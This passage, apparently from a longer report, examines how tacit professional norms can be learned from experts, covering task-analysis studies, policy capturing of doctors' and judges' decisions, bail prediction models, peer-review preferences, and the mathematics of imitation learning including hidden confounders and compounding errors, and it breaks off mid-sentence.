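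Interviews with experts can also uncover knowledge that a whole profession has failed to write down. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019) describes interviews in which neonatal intensive care nurses recalled difficult cases of early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Of the cues these nurses had used to spot it correctly, 36% appeared in neither the medical literature nor the training materials. The new cues included poor muscle tone and "sick eyes", and they went into textbooks for later students. A student who reads "sick eyes" knows to check the eyes but may not recognise the sign until someone points out a baby who has it.

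Trainees seem to learn a lot from material recovered this way. Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, reviewed twelve studies with 327 participants. They measured effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the typical spread within a group. Compared with conventional training, training based on task analysis raised procedural knowledge by 1.36 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 2.05) and surgical trainees' technical performance by 2.06 (1.17 to 2.96). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.36 means that the average trainee taught from task analysis knew more than about 91% of those taught conventionally.

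In one trial that Anderson and colleagues reviewed, 36 residents learned to replace a hip, half of them with a web-based tool built from task analysis and the rest with an operation manual and a video. In a simulated operation, the tool group took 28 minutes on average and made 29 errors, while the other group took 38 minutes and made 49.

The true effects are probably smaller than these estimates. Each pooled estimate comes from four small trials, and Edwards and colleagues had some concerns about bias. Only one study in the review reported outcomes for real patients. Trials also differed in what they gave the comparison group, which in one case received no extra material. In *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, Feldon and Stowe point out that earlier studies had a deeper problem because they changed the design of the lessons along with the source of their content. A well-made interactive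 app might beat a textbook chapter even if both contained the same information.

The trials don't isolate the effect of written guidelines either, since several of the tools combined text with video clips and audio. But the content that distinguished the tools from ordinary lessons came from asking experts better questions, and that content probably helped.

Medical students gained less than surgical trainees. The new training made no significant difference in the two trials of technical performance that enrolled only students. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some experience of surgery before they can use advice about its finer decisions. Students did gain factual knowledge in other trials, including one in which 100 students were tested on carpal tunnel surgery. Those who used a task-analysis app averaged 89.3%, compared with 75.6% for those who watched a video lecture.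 Knowing the steps may not have been enough for students to carry them out.

### Practice, instruction and day-old chicks

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent separated these two kinds of learning in 1984, in experiments on a simulated sugar factory. Participants chose the size of the workforce on each turn and tried to bring output to a target and keep it there. They didn't know the formula that determined output:

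output now = 2 × workers − previous output + a random error of −1, 0 or 1

The formula counts workers in hundreds and output in thousands of tons. Suppose the target is 9 and the last output was 7. Ignoring the random error, setting the workforce to 8 gives 16 − 7 = 9, which meets the target. A sensible manager would then keep the workforce at 8, and output would fall back to 16 − 9 = 7.

Practice made participants better at controlling the factory but no better at answering written questions about how it worked. Verbal instruction on how to reach and hold the target improved participants' answers but not their control of the factory. The instructed participants resembled Ryle's chess player, who can recite every maxim and still play badly.

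However, instruction did improve control when participants also had to talk through what they were doing. Talking alone had no effect. People seem to have been able to use the instruction but didn't apply it unless something made them. In a later study of the same kind of task, William Stanley and colleagues (1989) asked practised participants to write instructions for someone who had never tried it. The instructions eventually helped newcomers, so the writers could pass on some of what they knew, but their own control had improved well before they could explain it.

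The best evidence that a sentence can replace a lot of practice comes from poultry farming. Hatcheries want to separate male and female chicks in their first day of life, when they look almost identical. Experts glance at the cloaca, the opening under the tail, and sort about a thousand birds an hour with more than 98% accuracy. This skill takes years to learn, and philosophers like to cite chick sexers as experts who can't say how they do it.

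In 1987 Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar asked people with no experience to sex chicks from 18 photographs of their cloacas, including some rare and difficult ones. The novices got 60.5% right, where guessing would give 50%. They then read a short instruction on where to find one small structure and how to judge its shape, which bulges in males and is flat or hollow in females. On a second attempt they got 84% right, within the experts' range on the same photographs. The picture-by-picture correlation between their answers and the experts' rose from 0.21 to 0.82. LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis* cites the study as a case where analysing what experts perceive brought novices close to expert performance.

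The novices were not ready to work in a hatchery. They looked at still photographs for as long as they liked, whereas a sexer has to pick up a live chick, expose the right spot and decide in under half a second. But they used a few lines of text to learn the judgement that was supposed to be impossible to put into words.

Chick sexing suits written instruction better than giving bad news does, because a researcher can check each proposed cue against the chick's actual sex. The oncologist's pause can't be checked in the same way, since what respected oncologists do may differ from what patients prefer. A novice chick sexer can also take time to check a bulge, while the factory manager has to keep combining the instruction with the result of the last turn. A doctor in conversation is closer to the manager.

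### Telling against showing

The studies so far mostly compare one kind of explanation with another, or explanation with practice. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) directly compared explanation with demonstration in a two-player online game.

The learner moved a figure around a screen and collected objects worth plus or minus one point. There were eight kinds of object, which differed in colour (blue or pink), shape (square or triangle) and fill (solid or hollow). The rule for their values could be simple, such as "blue is good", or involve several features, such as "solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good". Only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, half the teachers sent the learner a chat message, and the other half replayed the level while the learner watched. At the end, learners said what each kind of object was worth.

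In the first experiment, with 416 people, telling worked better than showing, and its advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. The researchers' statistical model implies that a learner's odds of knowing an object's value were about 1.2 times as high with chat as with watching alone for the simplest rule, and about 3.6 times as high for the hardest. People who only watched tended to infer a rule that was too simple. For example, if the teacher collected mostly triangles, they might decide that all triangles were good. Someone who watched a prosecutor drop most first offenders' cases could similarly conclude that all first offenders' cases should be dropped.

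In a second experiment, with 568 people, some of the teachers couldn't see the objects' colours, shapes and fills. They could see which objects were worth collecting but not what the good ones had in common. Their demonstrations worked as well as before, but their messages became much less useful. They wrote things like "top left the top 2 are negative", which was true of that screen but didn't help with the next one.

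A teacher in this position is a good model of an expert with tacit knowledge. She knows the right answer in each case but can't name the features behind it, so her advice is poor but her behaviour is still a good guide. The experiment suggests that demonstrations should work better than written rules when experts can't identify the features they rely on, and that rules should work better when they can. It also suggests that a developer could make written rules the better choice by finding the features some other way, as Biederman and Shiffrar did for chick sexing, and writing the rule on the expert's behalf.

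An earlier paper from the same line of research, *Show or Tell?* (2020), describes demonstration as "robust but nonspecific". Language was more precise, but many teachers who could chat told learners at once that pink circles were the most valuable objects and mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. The doctor who says "give her time" may similarly be leaving out when to stop.

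Showing might have worked better if the teachers had put more effort into it. About 75% of the demonstrations in the second experiment simply scored the most points possible, as a player with no pupil would. But people can adapt their behaviour for an audience. In *Showing versus Doing*, participants who were demonstrating a task on a grid of tiles visited a wider variety of safe tiles than those who were just doing it. They also went back over their own path 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Going back wastes moves but lets the learner see that the tile is safe. Case files and recorded consultations almost all capture professionals trying to deal with a case rather than teach. A developer who paid experts to write demonstrations could ask them to vary the situation and make the important features obvious, and a model might learn more from each one.

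Gatto, Sirajuddin and colleagues (2025), in *When Rules Don't Cut It*, object that the teachers in Sumers's game weren't real experts. They had information that the learners lacked, but didn't face the expert's difficulty of turning habits into rules. Gatto and colleagues studied recordings of six robot-assisted prostate operations in which four senior surgeons taught trainees. They sorted the surgeons' remarks into those about the patient at hand, such as "Extra push down here", and rules for later use, such as "Artery's the thing that beats". Over 90% of the 735 teaching remarks concerned the patient at hand. The share was about the same for steps that surgeons rated complex (92%) and simple (91%), although Sumers's results might suggest that harder tasks would prompt more rules.

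This is weaker evidence against rules than it looks. Gatto and colleagues measured what surgeons said, not what trainees learned, and they ran no statistical tests because the sample was so small. A surgeon guiding a trainee's hands inside a patient has to talk mostly about that patient. The trainees were in their fifth year on average, so they had presumably encountered the general rules already. A remark like "extra push down here" is a comment on a case, not a silent demonstration or a written guideline. McDowell recommended this form of teaching, and neither half of Sumers's experiment allowed it.

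### The hidden curriculum

Medical educators use the term "hidden curriculum" for what students learn without anyone planning to teach it, including how senior doctors talk about patients, whom they promote and which behavior they tolerate. Its effects are the main evidence on what happens when people learn professional norms by watching whoever is around.

Vaidyanathan quotes a medical student who was shadowing a hospital chaplain and saw two people die within five minutes. While the chaplain was fetching paperwork, the mother of a girl who had just died began talking to the student, who started to cry. The student felt that the nurses were staring, and took this to mean that medical students should observe and not feel. The nurses may have thought that, but they may also have been staring out of sympathy or wondering whether to help. The student inferred a norm from a few ambiguous glances,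 and might have applied it in every later conversation with a bereaved parent.

Mistakes like this can spread. Students who believe that their peers and seniors care less about empathy than they themselves do may come to show less of it, and then discourage it in others. A norm of detachment could survive in a hospital where most people privately dislike it, because people copy what others appear to value.

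But students learn some of the hidden curriculum from explicit instructions rather than imitation. One mentor told students never to ask doctors anything they could look up, because the doctors would get annoyed. A physician told a student who asked about balancing work and family that anyone asking such questions might want to reconsider medicine. These instructions are general, like the official guidelines, and differ mainly in being things nobody would publish. A developer who trained a model only on what doctors say to one another would also be training it on instructions like these.

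It is also uncertain how much damage the hidden curriculum does. Decades of surveys have found that students become more cynical and less empathetic during medical school, and Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues (2009) placed the drop in empathy in the third year, when students start spending their days on the wards. The timing fits the idea that students copy their seniors, but they are also exhausted by then and may be protecting themselves. Jerry Colliver and colleagues (2010) re-examined the research and called reports of the decline "greatly exaggerated", and another study found that students read the same survey questions differently as they progress. Surveys that follow students through training can't separate the effect of cynical role models from that of the job's other strains.

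The interviews show that students can know a norm, believe in it and still act against it. One student, explaining why they did things that seemed wrong, told researchers "I've got to play the game", and hoped to practise differently after graduating.

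## Studies that compare what professionals say with what they decide

The student who talked of playing the game knew that their conduct didn't match their beliefs, but professionals are often unaware of such gaps. Researchers who compare professionals' decisions with their explanations have found doctors who stress facts that barely affect their prescriptions, and judges whose written reasons leave out what may have swayed them most. There is some support for ignoring the explanations and training a model to copy the decisions, because even a crude formula fitted to an expert's decisions often predicts outcomes better than the expert does. But decisions also reflect bias, haste and self-protection, and the model will copy these flaws too unless someone can distinguish them from the norm.

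### Policy capturing

Policy capturing means fitting a statistical model to a person's decisions to find out which facts drive them. Researchers usually proceed like this:

1. They list the facts that might matter and code each one as a number, such as 1 for a prior record and 0 for none.
2. They collect the person's decisions on many cases in which those facts vary.
3. They run a linear regression, which finds the weight for each fact that brings the weighted sum as close as possible to the decisions.
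4. They ask the person how much each fact mattered, and compare the answers with the fitted weights.

In a hypothetical example, a prosecutor reads eight theft cases and rates how likely she would be to bring charges in each, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prior record | Large sum | Position of trust | Her rating | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 22 | 20 |
| Yes | No | No | 58 | 60 |
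| No | Yes | No | 47 | 45 |
| No | No | Yes | 23 | 25 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 83 | 85 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 67 | 65 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 48 | 50 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92 | 90 |

The four cases with a prior record average 75 and the four without average 35, so a record adds 40 points. In the same way, a large sum adds 25 and a position of trust adds 5. (Simple averages give the regression weights here because the eight cases cover every combination of facts exactly once.) The fitted policy is:

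rating = 20 + 40 × prior record + 25 × large sum + 5 × position of trust

The prosecutor then divides 100 points among the three facts according to how much she thinks each influenced her, giving 40 to the record, 20 to the sum and 40 to the position of trust. The fitted weights, rescaled to add up to 100, are 57 for the record, 36 for the sum and 7 for the position of trust. So she believes that a breach of trust influences her as much as a criminal record does, but it has little effect on her decisions.

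Her mistake would matter to the bank clerk, who has no record, took a small sum and held a position of trust. She rated that case 23. If a developer wrote a guideline that kept the base of 20 and divided the other 70 points as she described, a model following it would rate the case 48.

Real files are harder to analyse because certain facts tend to occur together. If nearly every first offender in an office is also young, researchers can't use a regression to determine which fact led to leniency. Many researchers therefore write imaginary cases and vary the facts independently, which makes the cases somewhat less realistic. With either kind of case, they can find weights only for facts they thought to code. If an oncologist times her pauses by the patient's breathing and nobody recorded the breathing, a regression can't reveal that pattern.

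### What doctors think they weigh

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), Evans, Harries and colleagues used this method on family doctors around Plymouth, England. The doctors read descriptions of 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol and marked how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Each description gave 13 facts, which the researchers had varied almost independently. Afterwards, the doctors said whether each fact had made them more or less likely to prescribe and rated its influence from 0 to 10.

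| Fact | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose decisions showed this (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |

The last column counts only statistically significant weights, so it exaggerates the mismatch. With 130 cases and 13 facts, a doctor's small but real weight on family history could easily fall short of significance. But the average weights also show a mismatch. The median doctor rated the influence of family history at 7 and that of cholesterol at 9, yet the average fitted weight was 0.06 for family history and 0.38 for cholesterol.

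The doctors mostly erred by listing facts that they had hardly used. They were generally right when they said that a fact hadn't mattered, but not reliably right when they said that one had. Surgeons make the opposite error when they explain an operation, leaving out steps that they perform.

In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) tested and rejected two explanations for the mismatch, that the doctors knew their own policies but had trouble expressing them as numbers, and that the linear model had created it. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 30 family doctors chose which information to look at before deciding. Their ratings of each fact's influence corresponded better to what they had looked at than to what had affected their decisions. They seem to have known what they paid attention to and assumed that it had affected their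 decisions.

For a developer, the doctors' stated policy may be a better guide than their decisions. Family history does raise the risk of heart disease, and the doctors knew it. A model trained on the 130 decisions would learn to neglect family history, which the stated policy takes into account. Evans and colleagues think that combining so many risk factors in one's head is too hard, and they recommend clear guidelines and risk calculators.

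Smoking also raises the risk of heart disease, but 11 of the 33 doctors were significantly less likely to prescribe to smokers, and only three were more likely to. Some of these 11 doctors said that smoking was so much more dangerous than cholesterol that the drug would be a waste of money. Others wanted to withhold treatment until the patient quit. Evans and colleagues report that a third common view amounted to "why help someone who is unwilling to help themselves?" The regression gives all these doctors a negative weight on smoking, but the weight alone doesn't show whether they were making a clinical judgement, applying pressure or expressing disapproval.

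### Models that beat the experts they copy

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the fitted weights to make judgements in the expert's place. He had data on 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones, using each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. All 861 patients had an established diagnosis. Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's judgements, without using the diagnoses, and then checked whether the psychologist or the regression matched the diagnoses more closely.

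Of the 29 psychologists, 25 were less accurate than the regression models of their own judgements. On average, the psychologists' judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.31. The improvement is small but surprising, because the models' only information about mental illness came from the psychologists' judgements. Even when Goldberg built each model from about 86 patients and tested it on the other 775, the models were more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

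Goldberg's explanation is that people apply their own policies inconsistently. They get tired, bored or distracted, and judge the same case differently on different days. Suppose each judgement is the sum of a steady policy and a random error. The error is unrelated to the patient, so it lowers the correlation between the judgements and the truth. If the error's variance is 9/16 of the policy's, the correlation falls by a fifth, for example from 0.50 for a perfectly applied policy to 0.40. A regression averages over many decisions, which removes most of the error and leaves the policy.

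A regression also loses something. An expert may notice that two scores mean more in combination than separately, and a simple weighted sum misses this. An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work shows how the gain and the loss trade off:

expert's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the facts predicts the truth, and Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the expert's judgements. G is how closely those two weighted sums agree. C measures what the expert gets right that no weighted sum captures. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Replacing the psychologist with the weighted sum that predicts their judgements therefore gained about 0.07 in accuracy through consistency and lost about 0.05 by ignoring combinations of facts.

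Averaging the judgements of all 29 psychologists worked better still. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a model of that average. Averaging cancels individual errors while keeping what experts see in combinations of facts. However, it requires every expert to judge every case, and ordinary case files contain only one decision each.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, cast doubt on the idea that these models capture an expert's wisdom. He and Bernard Corrigan had compared them with models whose weights were random, except that each fact pushed the prediction in the right direction, and with models that gave every fact the same weight. The table shows correlations with the true outcome for three of their five examples.

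| Prediction | Experts or other judges | Models of those judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by fellow students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of students, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own or better, and equal weights beat both. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which facts to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored several features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long patients lived, but a regression on the same doctors' feature scores did.

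This makes unranked lists like the Department of Justice's nine considerations look more useful. If experts mainly contribute by choosing which facts matter and whether each counts for or against, a list can pass on most of that contribution. It also makes fitted weights look less trustworthy as a description of anyone's policy. Dawes points out that if two facts are unrelated, a score that counts the first double and a score that counts the second double have a correlation of 0.80. A few hundred decisions may not reveal which of these policies a prosecutor follows, although the two would lead to different decisions about a defendant with a serious charge and an excellent character.

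The advantage of models over people appears across many tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 task settings and almost 320,000 judgements. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of models of their judgements averaged 0.64. The advantage was smaller when people had expertise, and when they had to find and assess the relevant facts themselves instead of reading values supplied by an experimenter. Experts' judgements also contained more valid information that a weighted sum missed (C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices). Karelaia and Hogarth warn that a model's true advantage can only be measured on new cases, which most of these studies didn't use.

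An oncologist giving bad news has expertise and has to find the relevant facts in a patient's face, so a simple model should improve the judgments of professionals like her least. There is also nothing like Goldberg's diagnoses to check her judgments against.

### Bail

Bail decisions can be checked against whether released defendants return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied hundreds of thousands of cases in New York City, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear. They trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the facts in the file. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court.

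It is difficult to compare the algorithm with judges fairly because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this by relying on two facts: judges receive cases more or less at random, and they differ in strictness. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. The algorithm's choices prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' did. In a simulation of the whole city, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates.

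The researchers then repeated Goldberg's experiment with modern machine learning, training a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the same files. This model also outperformed the judges. It had only the files, while the judges also saw the defendants in person. Whatever they responded to in the courtroom, perhaps the defendant's manner or their own mood, seems to have made their predictions worse on the whole.

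But some of what this method discards as noise could be a norm. Suppose a judge releases a high-risk defendant who is the only carer for two small children, and the file doesn't mention the children. If the defendant misses court, the comparison counts the release as an error, although many of the judge's colleagues might have approved of it. A model trained to imitate the judges would not learn to make this exception, because its data doesn't include the reason for it. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for signs that judges were pursuing other goals and found that these didn't account for the algorithm's advantage. That supports their conclusion about prediction, but rare exceptions made for humane reasons would hardly affect a citywide average.

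Mandeep Dhami studied the same kind of decision in England, where magistrates decide whether to release defendants while their cases are pending. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), she compared two models of the decisions made in two courts. In the first, magistrates weigh and combine all the relevant information, as due process requires. In the second, they use a simple rule of thumb and follow what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench did. The rule of thumb predicted the magistrates' decisions better in both courts. Dhami called following these earlier decisions "passing the buck", and the earlier decisions themselves weren't significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

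A magistrate who follows the prosecution may be avoiding blame, since someone else will have recommended bail if the defendant absconds. The magistrate may also be short of time, or think that prosecutors know the case better. All three reasons would produce the same decisions. It is also unclear how widely the finding applies. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, tested a similar rule of thumb on 639 traffic-court files and didn't find that it beat a model that weighed several facts. Traffic sentencing is a different task from deciding bail, so both results can be right.

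### Judges' decisions and their written reasons

Judges often have to justify their decisions at length. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested how far those justifications can be trusted. They gave 32 US federal judges up to 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal, and independently varied two details of the case papers between judges. The precedent either favoured the defendant or went against him, and the defendant was described as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, although his character was irrelevant to the legal question.

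The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges upheld the less sympathetic defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other defendant's. Their written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but not the defendant's character. A model trained on the decisions would therefore learn to favour sympathetic defendants, while one trained on the written reasons would learn to follow precedent.

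With about 16 judges for each defendant, a gap of that size amounts to roughly seven judges, and the sympathy effect has not proved reliable. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) found no evidence of one when 61 federal judges decided a car-accident case, though it again found that the law itself had, at best, a weak influence. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar conclusion about precedent with 299 judges from seven countries. The precedent in the 2016 study was also weak, so judges who discounted it weren't necessarily ignoring the law. The finding that judges write about precedent as if it mattered more than it does seems fairly solid.

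Spamann and Klöhn gave the war-crimes appeal to 91 students at elite American law schools (*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, 2024). The precedent strongly affected the students' decisions and sympathy didn't, which is what the professors had expected of judges.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Like the students, GPT-4o followed precedent, and sympathy did not affect its decisions. They tried to make it decide more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and the two researchers edited, GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

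That summary attributes the model's formalism to its architecture, which the experiment can't show because Posner and Saran changed only the prompts. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o was trained on many judicial opinions and law textbooks, the same material students learn from, in which judges and professors explain decisions by precedent. If so, the model had learned how judges justify their decisions, and fine-tuning it on what judges decide might have changed its behaviour where prompting did not.

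It is debatable whether anyone should want that. The experimenters chose the "sympathy" in this experiment because it was legally irrelevant, and a defendant who gets a harsher ruling because he comes across badly has a reasonable complaint. This weakens the summary's suggestion that experienced judges depart from strict rules because they have learned when the rules produce injustice. Posner and Saran say that whether GPT-4o was a better or worse judge may depend on questions about the nature of law that scholars have argued over for centuries.

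### Peer review

Reviewers of scientific papers also have to give reasons for their scores. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society*, collected scores and comments for 26,731 papers submitted to 45 conferences, mostly in computer science. They used language models to look for qualities that reviewers reward without saying so.

The researchers paired papers whose scores differed by more than a standard deviation and showed a model summaries of 50 pairs. The model proposed five explanations for why one paper in a pair had done better, and another model checked each explanation against thousands of pairs. The researchers then took pairs that none of the explanations covered and asked for five new ones. After four rounds they had 20 explanations, which together covered 97% of the pairs.

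With no papers to look at, the model described good papers as rigorous. When it had to explain real scores, it relied more on how well a paper tells its story and relates its work to other research. The five explanations that gained most made up 61% of the model's final account of the scores, but only 21% of what reviewers mentioned in their comments. The five that lost most, largely to do with rigour, made up 17% of that account and 50% of the comments. Reviewers' written praise and criticism accounted for only 6% of the variation in their scores.

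That 6% is good evidence that the comments are a poor guide to the scores, though some of the rest must be ordinary disagreement between reviewers. The claim that storytelling explains the rest is weaker. A language model decided which paper in each pair told the better story, working from summaries that another model had written. A summary shows more clearly whether a paper is well framed than whether its proofs are sound, so the method may have favoured explanations about framing. Careful scientists may also both do rigorous work and write well, so the better-scored paper could tell the better story even if the reviewers cared only about rigour.

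Bao and colleagues present the unstated preferences as biases that benefit researchers from elite institutions, who know how to frame a paper. They may be right, but reviewers could also reasonably believe that a paper should explain how it relates to earlier work, and find it easier to write "the experiments are weak" than to explain why a paper feels unimportant. In that case, the preferences the model found are a tacit norm of good science, and a developer training a model to review papers should want to keep them.

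### Telling a norm from a bias

The same problem arises whenever someone tries to learn a norm from records. Suppose a regression on a prosecutor's files shows she is less likely to charge people who have jobs. Frederick and Stemen found prosecutors who deliberately considered employment because a conviction can cost someone their livelihood. She may be following that norm, but she may also be prejudiced in favor of employed people because she finds them more respectable, or be protecting herself from losing to the good lawyer she expects them to hire. Each motive would put the same negative weight on employment. Deleting employment from the data would remove the norm along with the other two motives, and a model might still recover the pattern from a home address.

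Collecting more files doesn't help, because a larger sample only measures the weight more precisely. Averaging over many prosecutors removes errors that point in different directions, such as those due to one person's bad morning, but leaves the errors they share. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a model of their judgements will reproduce them. Haste can also cause shared errors. If everyone in an overworked office accepts the police's recommendation when time is short, the habit will look like office policy.

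Experiments such as Spamann and Klöhn's can show that a fact influences decisions, which most records can't. But Spamann and Klöhn could call sympathy a bias only because they already knew that the defendant's character was irrelevant to the legal question. For a tacit norm, nobody has written down which facts are allowed to count, so an experiment alone can't show whether a fact's influence is a bias or part of the norm.

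When professionals are candid, the reasons they record can help supply the missing labels. The doctor who said that smokers didn't deserve help gave a developer the information needed to decide whether to copy that decision. But people are least likely to record the motives that developers most need to filter out. A prosecutor who drops a case for fear of losing it will probably write that the evidence was weak.

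A developer could instead show professionals the fitted policy and ask whether they would defend it to a colleague. Asking the Plymouth doctors might not have settled whether such a policy was acceptable. Some were open about treating smokers less readily, others said they would treat them more readily, and only some saw an ethical dilemma.

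## What imitation training picks up and what it misses

Suppose a developer has chosen which decisions to copy and has recordings of a thousand consultations by oncologists whom both patients and colleagues admire. A model trained on them may still miss what the doctors were responding to, and it may pick up habits that nobody noticed in the recordings. Some of these failures follow from the mathematics of imitation, while others surprised the researchers who ran the experiments.

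### The training objective

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(fragment | prompt, earlier fragments)

Here p is the probability the model gives a fragment of the expert's response, and the sum covers every fragment of every response. A word the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a word it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3. Suppose that at the same point in otherwise identical conversations, 70% of doctors say "I'm sorry" and 30% say "I wish I had better news". The model's average loss is lowest when it gives the two phrases probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

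The model learns how often experts respond in each way, given the information available to it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training with this loss amounts to estimating the probability of whole sequences of expert behaviour. If the model can match the expert exactly, a standard measure of the remaining gap shrinks in proportion as the number of recordings grows. But the formula doesn't account for why a doctor said something or whether it helped, and the limits on the information available to the model cause considerable problems.

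### What the transcript leaves out

Imagine a doctor who pauses 90% of the time when a patient is crying and 10% of the time otherwise. Thirty percent of her patients cry. The transcripts mark her pauses but not the tears, and nothing else in them shows who was crying. The share of conversations in which she pauses is:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

The model therefore learns to pause 34% of the time with every patient, which is far too rarely for those in tears and too often for the rest, and more transcripts won't fix this. A developer who checked only how often the model pauses overall would find a perfect match with the doctor's rate. If the developer set the model to always choose the most likely response, it would never pause.

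A partial clue helps a little. Suppose 60% of crying patients and 10% of the others break off mid-sentence, and the transcripts show these breaks. The model would then pause 68% of the time after a broken-off sentence and 23% of the time otherwise, which gives the last row of this table.

| Who is pausing | Patient crying | Patient not crying |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 90% | 10% |
| Model, no sign of tears in the transcripts | 34% | 34% |
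| Model, broken-off sentences in the transcripts | 50% | 27% |

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example from driving. Drones film cars on a highway, recording their positions and speeds but not the tail lights that drivers respond to. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, the driver always makes the right choice and scores 1. A model that reproduces the recorded behaviour perfectly scores 0.5, no better than tossing a coin, because the right choice depends on the unrecorded tail lights.

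Zhang and colleagues also worked out when missing information does no harm. Roughly, a copy can do as well as the expert if the facts it can see account for every connection between the action and the outcome, apart from the action's own effect. Suppose the doctor pauses longer on quiet afternoons, but the time of day makes no difference to what patients need. A model that doesn't know the time will pause for an average length, and its patients will do as well on average as hers. Missing a patient's tears can do harm because tears affect both what the doctor does and what the patient needs.

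A developer collecting consultations should therefore ask doctors what they were looking at, and have someone watch the video and mark tears, gaze and breathing in the transcript. This works only if the finished model can also detect those things. A chatbot that reads typed messages can't see tears, and the doctors' recordings contain few examples of what to do instead, since a doctor who can see her patient crying has no need to ask. A written guideline could tell the model to ask. If the model will have a camera but its training transcripts left out the tears, the written rule "pause when the patient cries" would also supply the missing connection between crying and pausing.

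### Mistakes that build up

A consultation may have twenty turns or more, and the model's early replies affect what the patient says later. If the model says something tactless in the third turn, the patient may become angry or fall silent in ways that patients of admired oncologists rarely do. The model then has few examples to draw on and is more likely to make another mistake.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell showed that a model with an error rate of ε in the situations that experts get into may make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it acts on its own (restated in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*). With an error rate of 1% and twenty turns, mistakes that don't affect later turns would add up to 0.2 per conversation on average, while the bound allows up to 4. If the first mistake causes a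 mistake on every later turn, the model averages about 2 per conversation, and about 7 if the conversation lasts forty turns.

Their remedy, called DAgger, is to collect demonstrations in the situations that the learner itself gets into:

1. Train the model on the expert's conversations.
2. Let the model conduct conversations of its own.
3. Ask the expert what she would have said at each point in them.
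4. Add her answers to the training data, retrain the model and repeat.

This replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. DAgger worked better than earlier methods in a video racing game and in Super Mario Bros. To teach a model to deliver bad news, a developer could have it talk to actors playing patients and ask oncologists to correct it turn by turn. This would help more with mistakes that an expert can repair, such as a clumsy phrase, than with those that can't be undone, such as telling a patient a prognosis they had asked not to hear.

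Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that ordinary imitation is often less fragile than the older bound suggests. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that

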